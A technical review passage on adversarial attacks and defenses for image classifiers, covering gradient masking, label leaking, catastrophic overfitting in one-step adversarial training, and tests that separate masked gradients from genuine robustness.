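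The perturbations from the adversarially trained network were also weak against undefended targets. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those computed on the adversarially trained version. Overfitting to a familiar pattern would not explain this difference, because Inception v4 had no adversarial training.

Other measurements point to curvature in the loss. The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 on the ordinary network to 0.02 on the trained one, so the two attacks moved in almost unrelated directions. The average gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which rules out a loss too flat near the data as the explanation. In plots, the loss curved sharply close to the input, and the gradient there poorly predicted the loss in the rest of the box.

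They also compared losses on 1,000 test images, but their wording is confusing. They write that the one-step attack gets "within 19%" of the optimum loss on the ordinary network and that this ratio "drops to 7%" on the trained one. Taken literally, this would mean the attack came closer to the optimum after adversarial training. The figures fit their conclusion only if they are the share of the best known loss that the attack reaches, 19% before adversarial training and 7% after. They later treat a rise in the ratio as an improvement, which is consistent with this reading.

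### A random step first

If the misleading curvature lies close to the input, an attack can avoid it by moving away from the input before computing a gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used half the perturbation budget for a step in a random direction and the other half for a gradient step from the new point. This attack computes one gradient, like FGSM, yet it raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%.

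It did better than two gradient steps, which reached 58.3%. The attacks differ mainly in their first half-step, so on this network a random direction was more useful than the gradient at the clean input. On the trained Inception ResNet v2, a milder case, two gradient steps still did slightly more damage.

Training against the random-step attack did not solve the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a model this way on MNIST, its accuracy was over 90% under that attack but 18.0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

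### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had found an odder symptom: a network that was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Inception v3, trained and tested with ordinary FGSM, classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 87.0% of attacked ones at a budget of 16 levels. An attack should never do worse than leaving the image alone, because the unchanged image is always within the budget. Here, FGSM must have corrected the network's answer on at least one image in ten.

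They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, which produces a simple, predictable pattern. They suggested the network learns to recognize this pattern and read the label from it. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. The effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the true label. They therefore recommended one-step attacks that don't use the true label, such as a step toward the least likely class.

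That advice addressed label leaking but not gradient masking, since the network that Tramèr and colleagues examined had trained on the recommended attack. Recognizing a pattern may not fully explain label leaking either. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on least-likely-class steps alone and then tested it with FGSM at 16 levels. Accuracy rose from 92.3% on clean images to 95.2%, although the network had never trained on perturbations made with the true label. An iterative attack at 4 levels cut accuracy to 9.2%.

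In a smaller network trained the same way, the gradient's correlation with the gradient at the clean image became slightly negative between about one and three color levels along the FGSM direction. From there, moving farther in that direction tends to lower the loss. This is the same rise and fall seen in model B, and it would produce label leaking without the network recognizing a pattern.

### Attacks that the model cannot weaken

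To separate the attack from the model being trained, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training. For each batch, the program randomly chooses whether to compute the adversarial examples on the current network or on one of several previously trained networks, whose weights stay fixed. Updating the current network can lower its loss on examples from the fixed networks but cannot change those examples, so curving its loss near the clean input no longer makes these attacks fail.

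Across several attacks transferred from networks that had played no part in training, the highest error rate was 40.8% for the original adversarially trained Inception v3 and 33.4% for the better of two ensemble-trained versions. For Inception ResNet v2, it was 34.5% with the original adversarial training and 27.0% with ensemble training, not far above the 20.2% error on clean images. The direct one-step attack also recovered some of its strength on Inception v3, reaching as much as 18% of the best known loss, up from 7%. Two gradient steps again did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step.

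The direct one-step attack caused more errors on the ensemble-trained Inception v3 than before, 43.3% instead of 26.6%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the smaller share of examples from this attack in training, but less gradient masking would have the same effect, so the increase isn't necessarily a setback.

White-box robustness remains unsolved. Random-step and iterative attacks with access to the weights caused about as many errors as they did on the original trained network. This is understandable, because attacks computed on another network don't target weaknesses specific to the network being trained. The supporting theorem is similarly limited, because it bounds the error under a future black-box attack only if that attack is, on average, not much stronger than the fixed attacks used in training.

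Na and colleagues found the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where an ensemble-trained network kept 21.1% accuracy under an iterative attack with 4 levels. Their cascade adversarial training uses iterative examples from a network that has already had adversarial training. Combined with a penalty that keeps the network's internal representations of clean and attacked images close, it raised accuracy to 42.5%. This was the variant that needed less computation in the ICLR study, where a stronger attack at nearly the same budget reduced its accuracy to only about 15%, compared with over 70% for PGD training.

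Using more steps in the training attack is a more direct remedy, since gradient masking is less likely to defeat a longer search. In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue that even multi-step training can reach a degenerate minimum. They attacked a PGD-trained MNIST network using gradients averaged over random noise. When they limited the Euclidean length of the change instead of its largest entry, accuracy was 92.8% under PGD but zero under the new attack, so the network clearly masks its gradients for that kind of budget. Under the maximum-norm budget used in training, however, the new attack lowered accuracy only from 92.5% to 91.3%, which is little evidence of a degenerate minimum in the training objective itself. They did not see similar results on CIFAR-10.

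### Less informative gradients as a defense

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) present uninformative gradients as an advantage. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network guesses a class, partly at random, and training reinforces correct guesses. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under a 250-step PGD attack, compared with 5.00% for the same design with ordinary supervised training. It lost only about two percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

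Their explanation is that the attack cannot make progress. Successive gradients during PGD had a cosine of about 0.8 on the supervised network and about −0.2 on the other network, where the attack kept reversing direction. The other network's gradients were also about one sixth as long. They prove that small gradients limit how much the loss can rise along PGD's path. The theorem does not cover points off that path, so a masked model can satisfy it as easily as a robust one.

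Transfer attacks show that the reinforcement-learning network still has adversarial examples. Examples computed on the supervised network reduced its accuracy to 8.29%. Examples computed on the reinforcement-learning network left the supervised network with 48.45% accuracy, so these perturbations were weak against both networks, as with the ImageNet networks. Square, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, reduced accuracy to 11.96% for the reinforcement-learning network and 11.6% for the supervised one.

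The paper's tables allow an estimate of the masking. The PGD attack above limits the Euclidean length of the change. A change of at most 16/255 in each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 numbers has a Euclidean length of at most 16/255 × √3072, or about 3.48, so a Euclidean budget of 3.5 allows every such change. PGD with the maximum-norm budget of 16/255 left the reinforcement-learning network with 4.18% accuracy, but the reported accuracy under PGD with the larger Euclidean budget was 65.52%. If both figures describe the same trained network, masking accounts for at least 61 points of the higher one. The same comparison gives 14 points for the supervised network, so the Euclidean attack was rather weak even there.

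Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning alone leaves the adversarial examples in place, and propose combining it with adversarial training. The combined method's 48.63% accuracy under the Euclidean PGD attack, with a budget of 7.0, is mostly due to masking by the same argument, because maximum-norm PGD at 16/255 left 8.49%. But the combined method also did better than supervised adversarial training under attacks that don't use its gradients. Its accuracy was 32.41% against 19.55% under Square, and 30.88% against 9.53% on examples transferred from the ordinary supervised network. Misleading gradients cannot explain those differences, so some of the improvement on CIFAR-10 is probably real.

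It is less clear that reinforcement learning is the cause. The reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the supervised ones for 100, so a fair comparison would run supervised adversarial training for 2,000 passes too. The advantage also nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, a version of the data set with 100 classes. There the combined method was about one point better under Square and one point worse under the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack, and it was less accurate on clean images. Zou and colleagues have not yet tried attacks designed specifically for these networks. The thermometer and random-resizing defenses also looked strong until someone designed such attacks for them.

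## How one-step training loses its robustness partway through

When a network is trained against FGSM, its robustness to multi-step attacks often rises for several epochs (passes through the training data), then vanishes within about one epoch and rarely returns. This is catastrophic overfitting, a sudden move to the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. The name is a little misleading, because the network has overfitted to an attack, not to its training images. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define it as a sudden rise in accuracy under the training attack and a sudden fall under a stronger one, on both training and test images.

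When one-step training loses its robustness, the training run itself still looks normal. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, by Chao Pan, follows an 18-layer network training on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the FGSM attack used for training still failed to fool the network. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 of 100 with all three random seeds.

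Collapses are hard to predict from logs kept once per epoch. Pan tried statistics such as rising variance, but they predicted only three of eleven collapses. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy isn't a reliable sign either, since healthy runs sometimes showed gaps of 15 points.

### The collapse batch by batch

Pan therefore repeated the run and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches, or about a quarter of an epoch. One was the current training weights w. The other was their exponential moving average w̄, which changes slowly because each batch contributes very little:

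w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

Between the last robust checkpoint and the next one, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD-10 made to the images fell from 0.82 to 0.00. If both attacks had changed every color value by the full budget, a cosine of 0.82 would mean that they moved 91% of the values in the same direction, and a cosine of zero would mean 50%, the level expected by chance. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout, with PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% and a cosine of 0.75–0.83.

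Even more frequent measurements show that the two attacks diverged before robustness fell. The cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy then dropped within about 75 batches. *SORA* tracks a different cosine, between the gradient that FGSM uses and the gradient at the attacked image, which takes almost no extra computation during training. In its CIFAR-10 run, this cosine began to fall near batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

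After the collapse, a weak multi-step attack is as misleading as FGSM. Pan found that accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, which would have suggested that robustness was improving, even as PGD-10 was defeating the network. The weak attack's steps were 2/255, so it could move at most 6/255 from its starting point, and the gradients it followed had become unreliable.

The collapse reaches some images earlier than others. Among the validation images that the network had classified robustly, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. In the healthy network, the correct class had a smaller lead in raw score on these early failures (a median of 1.02 against 1.62). A second network, trained independently, lost images in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48). *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found a related pattern by training on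 separate subsets of the data. As the attack's step size grew, subsets of images with large gradients collapsed first.

### Small steps that do more damage than large ones

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured where the remaining adversarial examples lay. Before the collapse, longer steps in the FGSM direction lowered accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step, or 1.6/255, and rose again as the step got longer. Model B's loss likewise peaks partway along the FGSM direction.

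*SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting. Its collapsed network, trained at 8/255, remained accurate against FGSM steps of 6/255 but not against steps of 2/255. *SORA* argues that a large, fixed step lets training lower the loss only at the distance where the attack lands, while the loss closer to the image can rise.

That explanation describes the end state well, but the order of events casts doubt on it as the first cause. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed a run just before its collapse and examined it batch by batch. The network was robust for about 140 batches. Over the next 250, PGD-10 accuracy fell to zero, and FGSM steps of every length became about equally harmless. Short steps began to do more damage than long ones only after that. In this run, FGSM stopped working before the region of wrong answers appeared along its path.

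### The weight-drift account

Pan's explanation concerns the path that the weights take. For twelve checkpoints, six before the collapse and six after, Pan evaluated networks along the straight line from the averaged weights to the training weights:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α from 0 to 1

At each point, Pan recomputed the FGSM attack and measured the training loss and PGD-10 accuracy. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along any path and was no lower at the collapsed end. But on the six paths that led to collapsed weights, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77%. The steep drop began at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8.

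Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, training does little to push the weights back, so they can drift until the model is no longer robust. In Pan's example, one such direction is a change to the last layer that raises the correct class's score further above the others. Like very large scores, this change masks gradients, so attacks with few steps stall, although longer attacks can still find the boundary between classes.

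The 7.5% figure may make the path look flatter than it is. Pan followed the protocol of Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares more than twenty fast training methods. The protocol uses label smoothing, which gives part of the target probability to the wrong classes. If they get 40%, the loss on ten classes can't fall below about 1.55, and guessing all classes equally gives 2.3. If the loss was measured with those labels, a 7.5% change from 1.9 would be 0.14, nearly a fifth of the range between guessing and the minimum. The contrast with the fall in robustness would still be large, but smaller than the percentages suggest.

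A flat path also doesn't explain why the weights follow it. A large network has many directions in which the training loss barely changes, and random noise alone gives no reason to expect all three seeds to collapse within the same three epochs. Something probably pushes the weights toward the collapsed region. Pan accepts that this happens in plain FGSM, whose drift has what the paper calls a persistent bias.

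The averaged weights resist the collapse partly because they change slowly. A hundred batches make up only about 5% of the average, so the average could hardly have followed such a quick collapse. Pan argues instead that random drift grows over time while its average shrinks, but the running average of a random walk also grows, with about a third of the walk's variance. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs, the average collapsed in four of eleven cases, 6 to 24 epochs after the training weights did, and never collapsed in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it eventually collapsed in all nine cases that Pan could trace.

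### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the averaged weights are still robust when the training weights collapse, copying them back should restore the run's robustness. Pan measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch and resets the weights to their average when accuracy is more than 8 points below its best. Healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best, and every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and a run may have no more than five.

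Pan combined this rule with a one-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Without resets, this method collapsed on two of four CIFAR-10 seeds. The collapsed networks scored about 7.5% under AutoAttack, and the other two about 50.7%. With resets, all four runs finished between 50.2% and 50.6%. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but took roughly twice as long.

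The results for individual seeds support the reset less than these totals do. Seeds 1 and 2 had collapsed without the rule. When Pan added it, only seed 2 triggered resets. Seed 1 finished at 50.40% without one, so the rule can't have prevented a collapse there. Pan notes that even adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers and can change which seeds collapse. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, the formal runs triggered no resets, so the good results there came from the underlying method.

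The evidence is stronger for seed 2. When Pan raised the threshold from 8 points to 10, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%. A reset fixed in advance at epoch 18, without detection, gave 49.99%. The reset therefore works if it comes in time. Pan calculates, however, that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

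The reset barely helps plain FGSM training, with a final AutoAttack accuracy of 38.34%, compared with 37.28% for plain FGSM in Pan and Yao's benchmark, which already uses averaged weights and keeps the best checkpoint. The persistent bias moves the average in the same direction as the training weights, so each reset returns the model to worse weights. When Pan removed the limits on resets, the rule triggered 68 of them in 100 epochs. According to Pan, the penalties in the other method suppress this bias, so the average stays robust and the model can be reset to it.

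### Features that are easy to learn

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked to the data for the cause of the bias. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 picture, one pattern for each class, and varied its strength β. FGSM training at ε = 4/255 or 6/255 did not collapse on the original pictures, but it did on the altered ones when β was close to ε.

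Suppose β is 8/255 and ε is 6/255. An attacker can remove all but 2/255 of the pattern, and the rest of the picture can easily obscure what remains. The pattern identifies every clean picture, but a robust network also has to use the picture's own content. Networks ignored the pattern when it was much weaker than the budget, and could classify robustly from it alone when it was much stronger.

To find out what the networks had learned, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on pictures that carried the pattern of a wrong class. A network with ordinary training had almost zero accuracy, which means it relied on the pattern alone. A PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the picture. The FGSM-trained network also used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, then behaved like the network with ordinary training.

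They propose that combining the two kinds of information makes the network more nonlinear. The curvature of the loss rose at first under both FGSM and PGD training. With PGD it leveled off, because a multi-step attack still finds the high losses that curvature creates, and training then lowers them. With FGSM the curvature kept growing until the attack failed, and it ended about 100 times as high as with PGD. Once the attack had failed, training did not penalize the network for relying on the easy pattern.

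A control experiment by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues supports this. They removed from each picture whatever overlapped with the added patterns, so the picture could no longer obscure them. The curvature stayed low, and FGSM training did not collapse at any of the settings they tried. This is better evidence about cause than measurements taken during a collapse, because they changed the data and observed the effect.

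Whether the same process causes collapses on unmodified images is less certain. Curvature follows a similar course there, and removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 prevented the collapse at ε = 8/255, raising robust accuracy after FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%. But at 16/255, robust accuracy with the filtered images was still 0.0%, so fine detail can't be the only kind of feature involved.

### The comparison with backdoors

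A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network during training. The network works normally until an input contains a particular trigger. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a collapsed network has a similar structure, with one pathway for the picture and another that identifies the correct class from the FGSM perturbation. Their account resembles Kurakin and colleagues' explanation of label leaking.

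At ε = 16/255, FGSM training with a random start finished with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding a penalty when the perturbations for a class resembled their class average raised this to 14.8%. Collapsed networks also had some weights far from the average for their layer. Penalizing those outliers gave 15.7%, while an ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent the collapse. Since many other penalties also prevent it, these results are better evidence that the two penalties work than of why they work.

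Some measurements don't fit the idea that the perturbations contain a strong trigger. Perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse but overlapped almost completely afterwards. Zhao and colleagues explain the overlap by arguing that the class signal is only a small part of each perturbation. A useful signal should also make attacked images easier to classify than clean ones. But in seven of the eight collapsed networks they report, test accuracy was lower under FGSM than on clean images, though the test attack may have differed slightly from the one used in training.

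In a more informative experiment, they trained a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch and then resumed FGSM training. This restored robustness, but the collapse tended to return. Pan describes FGSM training after the collapse as training on effectively clean data. If the attacked images were equivalent to clean ones, an extra epoch of clean training should have changed little. The perturbations must therefore still affect what the network learns, even when they no longer fool it.

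### Features that several classes share

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) examine what a network loses. Some features help with more than one class, as wheels do for cars and trucks. To measure this overlap, they list how much every internal feature contributes to each class's score on attacked images. They then compute the cosine between the lists for each pair of classes and add up the positive values. With ten classes and each pair counted in both directions, the total is at most 90.

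After a collapse in one-step training, the total fell to 2.1. In multi-step training at ε = 8/255, it was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 by the end, after a gradual loss of robustness on new images that researchers call robust overfitting. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is also a mechanism behind catastrophic overfitting.

The measurements don't establish that losing shared features causes the collapse. Networks with ordinary training also score much lower than adversarially trained ones, so a low total may accompany a lack of robustness without causing it. Wei and colleagues compare a checkpoint from before the collapse with one from after it, which doesn't show whether the network lost the shared features or the robustness first.

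### How far the explanations agree

Most of these findings are compatible. The feature account explains what pushes the network toward collapse, which Pan's account does not. Easily learned features raise clean accuracy, and the network can rely on them once FGSM stops finding the changes that make them fail. Pan's interpolation shows why the training loss does not prevent this. The network would then lose shared features, since it needs them less when it can rely on simple cues for each class. The rise in clean accuracy from 73% to 80% during the collapse fits this combined explanation better than it fits random drift.

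The accounts disagree about whether the perturbations contain a class signal. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that after the collapse, FGSM perturbations no longer lined up with the added patterns, although the network relied heavily on those patterns. They describe the new directions as meaningless. Zhao and colleagues' explanation requires the perturbations to contain at least a weak class signal. The clean-training result supports the presence of some signal, but it can be explained without a separate pathway.

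It is also unclear whether a few abnormal weights cause the collapse. Pan reset the layers that held the top 20% of the weight change to their healthy values, but PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. Outliers scattered over many layers could still matter.

### Collapses with other attacks

A random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's CIFAR-10 runs, FGSM training collapsed at budgets above 5/255 without a random start and above 8/255 with one. They also trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the nearest class boundary and moves only slightly past it. At 8/255, robustness began to fall at epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, a much slower decline than with FGSM. DeepFool's steps became shorter until they were too small to fool the model, and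 no region of wrong answers opened up between the image and the attacked point. Epsilon overfitting can't explain this collapse because it depends on a fixed step size.

Using more than one step doesn't always prevent this loss of robustness. *ZeroGrad* (2021) reports that two-step PGD training at 16/255 sometimes ended with poor robustness. *Mind the box* (2021) observed catastrophic overfitting in multi-step training when the budget limited the sum of all changes to an image. The paper suggests this happened because the attack always altered a similar number of color values and so left many of the allowed changes untried. Training with a ten-step attack that varied this number produced a network with 60.3% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for that budget.

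Another kind of budget limits how many pixels an attacker may change but not by how much. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, allowed changes to 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. Training with a one-step attack gave 0.0% robust accuracy, compared with 36.2% for twenty steps. They then shrank the one-step changes to test whether smaller versions would fool the network, as they do after an FGSM collapse. Accuracy was 77.5% on clean images, never fell below 69.1% at the sizes they tried, and reached 90.4% with the full change. The training attack had been altering the wrong pixels, so adjusting its step size could not have fixed the problem.

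In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), training on CIFAR-10 remained stable when the Euclidean length of the change was limited to 32/255, but collapsed under a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. This comparison is weak evidence about which kind of budget is safer, because the maximum-norm budget allows changes nearly fourteen times as long in Euclidean terms. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did produce collapses under a Euclidean budget by adding their patterns.

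In some cases, PGD misses the collapse too. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added patterns to images from 100 ImageNet classes, PGD could not find adversarial examples for the collapsed networks, but AutoAttack could. Pan and Yao's results suggest that this also happens on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. Over three runs, a one-step method called ELLE averaged 50.7% accuracy under PGD-10, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Under AutoAttack it averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which is what two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give. The benchmark selects final checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy, so it would have kept the failed network as a robust one.

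## Tests that tell masking from robustness

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, because anyone can run the model on the altered input and see the wrong answer, but a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness, since the attack may have been too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a claim of robustness, which covers every possible attack, to a theorem, and the tests behind it to a proof. A flaw in the tests, like a hole in a proof, means that nobody should rely on the claim, even if no successful attack is known.

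Most tests for masking can show only that a reported robust accuracy is too high.

### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to an input can flip the model's answer. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on ideal robust accuracy, and accuracy under the strongest attack tried is an upper bound.

The simplest certificates multiply the budget by the steepest slope anywhere in the box and add the result to the loss at δ = 0. Model A has a slope of 0.1 everywhere, so at ε = 1 its loss cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is its true maximum. Model B's slope is steepest at δ = −1, where its absolute value is 7.2, so its bound is 0.3 + 7.2 = 7.5. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, since the true maximum is 3.0. Small steps from 0 found only 0.54. Splitting the range at δ = −0.5, where the loss is 0.725,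 tightens the bound to 4.3. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each one gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces to check.

Developers can train networks to have tighter provable bounds, but Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that these networks were still less robust than adversarially trained ones. Certificates also depend on correct software. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, recounts that one benchmark exposed bugs in three established verification programs. For most networks, the practical alternative is to attack them and then check how well the attack searched for adversarial examples.

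### More steps and larger budgets

Athalye and colleagues listed five behaviors that often accompany obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the change sometimes fail.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

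Any of these is good evidence that a search has failed. Their absence is much weaker evidence that it has succeeded.

Adding steps and random starts to an attack detects a search that stopped too early. *Guidance Through Surrogate*, by Naseer, Khan and colleagues, tested feature scattering, a form of adversarial training that uses label smoothing. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy fell from 60.6% under ten PGD steps to 25.7% under a hundred, so a longer attack was enough to reveal the problem. On CIFAR-10, a hundred steps lowered accuracy only from 70.9% to 68.6%, but a different attack lowered it to 40.9%. When more steps barely lower accuracy, the search can be stuck, as it was at model B's peak of 0.54.

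A steady decline isn't conclusive either. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that its defense lost accuracy with each increase in PGD steps, and interprets this as a sign that the attack had not stalled. But if accuracy is still falling at the largest number of steps, the last figure probably overstates the defense's robustness.

With an unlimited budget, an attacker can turn every picture the same shade of gray, so a working attack should reduce any classifier's accuracy to 0%. Gomes (2022) ran this test on published CIFAR-10 defenses in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. Adversarial interpolation kept 4% accuracy under unlimited PGD and failed the test. Feature scattering fell to 0% and passed, although AutoAttack later cut both defenses to 39.0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

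Comparing results across budgets is more sensitive. Adversarial interpolation kept 70.0% accuracy against PGD at 16/255 but only 39.0% against AutoAttack at 8/255, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 31% of the images. For feature scattering, the same comparison shows that PGD missed them for at least 22.5%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found a related symptom in one of its voting networks, where a larger ε did not consistently make Auto-PGD more successful.

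### Attacks that do not use the gradient

A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so a black-box attack that does more damage shows that the white-box search missed something. Transfer attacks exposed the adversarially trained ImageNet networks of Tramèr and colleagues in this way. Another option is SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the loss alone. It draws a vector Δ of random +1s and −1s, measures the loss on both sides of the input, and averages the result over several draws:

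estimated gradient = average of Δ · [ L(θ, x + αΔ, y) − L(θ, x − αΔ, y) ] / 2α

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used SPSA to check a whole family of models. A kernel machine classifies an input by measuring its similarity to every training example and adding up weighted votes. A random-feature classifier approximates this with a large number of random waves, which is cheaper on large data sets. They tested these models on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and a set of digits. Here are some of their accuracies at 8/255, in percent:

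| Model | Data | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, Laplacian kernel | Fashion-MNIST | 66.3 | 78.6 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | KMNIST | 83.0 | 90.1 |
| Random features, Gaussian kernel | Fashion-MNIST | 42.9 | 49.2 |
| Random features, Laplacian kernel | KMNIST | 84.6 | 30.1 |

SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD on every type of model except random-feature classifiers with a Laplacian kernel. At 40/255, the last model in the table had an implausibly high 71.2% accuracy under PGD, but only 8.1% under SPSA, which is worse than guessing among ten classes.

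Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the waves' frequencies, which come from a distribution with many extreme values. A made-up example shows how a high-frequency wave can give the gradient the wrong sign. Suppose that changing one input by δ raises the loss by δ − 0.01 sin(500δ). The ripple is only 0.01 high, and the loss rises overall as δ increases. But the slope at 0 is 1 − 5 = −4, so FGSM decreases the input. SPSA with α = 0.1 compares points on either side of many ripples, estimates a slope of about 1.03 and increases the input.

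The check is less informative about models that passed it, because SPSA was often a poor attack, though Yadav and colleagues write at one point that passing confirms the absence of masking. PGD at 40/255 reduced the KMNIST accuracy of a support vector machine with a Laplacian kernel to 11.4%, while SPSA reduced it only to 69.2%. SPSA missed so many of the adversarial examples PGD found that it could also have missed many that PGD did not find. Both attacks follow the local slope of the loss, so a flat loss would stop both.

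Gomes's results include two such misses. Adversarial interpolation had 73.0% accuracy under SPSA and 73.5% under PGD, and feature scattering had 67.0% and 67.5%. Gomes seems to have used only one or two hundred test images, so these half-point differences are too small to be meaningful. The comparison did not reveal that accuracy was much lower under AutoAttack.

Counting the images that only a gradient-free attack breaks is a better test than comparing the attacks' average success rates. A gradient-free attack can be weaker overall and still break images that a gradient attack could not, and each of those images proves that the gradient search failed. AutoAttack provides this count if it reports results after each stage. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, FAB and Square broke no images that Auto-PGD had failed to break, as expected from a network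 that doesn't mask its gradients.

Accuracy under Square has to be compared with accuracy under a gradient attack alone, because the standard AutoAttack includes Square and so can't leave a higher accuracy than Square does. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* compared Square with a version of AutoAttack for randomized models and found the expected order, with 81.8% accuracy under Square and 76.6% under AutoAttack. The paper still warns, based on its transfer attacks, that stronger attacks might lower the figure.

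### Plots, slopes and cosines

Other tests measure the loss around an input. When Gomes plotted loss along the gradient direction, it rose quickly and stayed high on ordinary networks, and rose much less on robust ones. On networks that masked their gradients, it rose sharply near the image and then fell. Such a plot can reveal a misleading gradient, but it covers only one line in a space of 3,072 dimensions. For model B, a plot of positive δ shows the suspicious rise and fall but misses the loss of 3.0 at δ = −1.

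*DRIFT* (2025) checked whether the gradient was numerically correct. For each image, it compared the slope that the gradient predicts in ten random directions with the measured change in loss over a tiny step. The two agreed closely, and the gradients neither vanished nor exploded, so the paper concluded that its defense did not mask them. This check is good at finding broken derivatives and programming errors, but a correct gradient can still mislead an attack. Model B would pass, since its slope at zero is 0.2 and the measured slope over a step of 0.01 to each side is 0.1998.

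Cosine measures cover a longer distance. Gomes tested several measures on 25 networks and recommended the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations and the cosine between successive PGD perturbations. The measure Gomes judged least successful uses DeepFool to find a nearby point on the class boundary, then compares the gradient there with the gradient at the image. The table gives results for six of the networks, with accuracies in percent at 8/255.

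| Network | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD cosine | Image–boundary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| PGD training | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Gradient clipping | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Feature scattering | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

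The FGSM–PGD cosine was as low on the ordinary network as on the collapsed one. A low value therefore shows that a single gradient step poorly predicts the direction PGD finds, which is normal for an undefended network. It is a sign of masking when the network also appears robust or when the value falls suddenly during training. Gomes adds that normal values depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs its own robust network for comparison.

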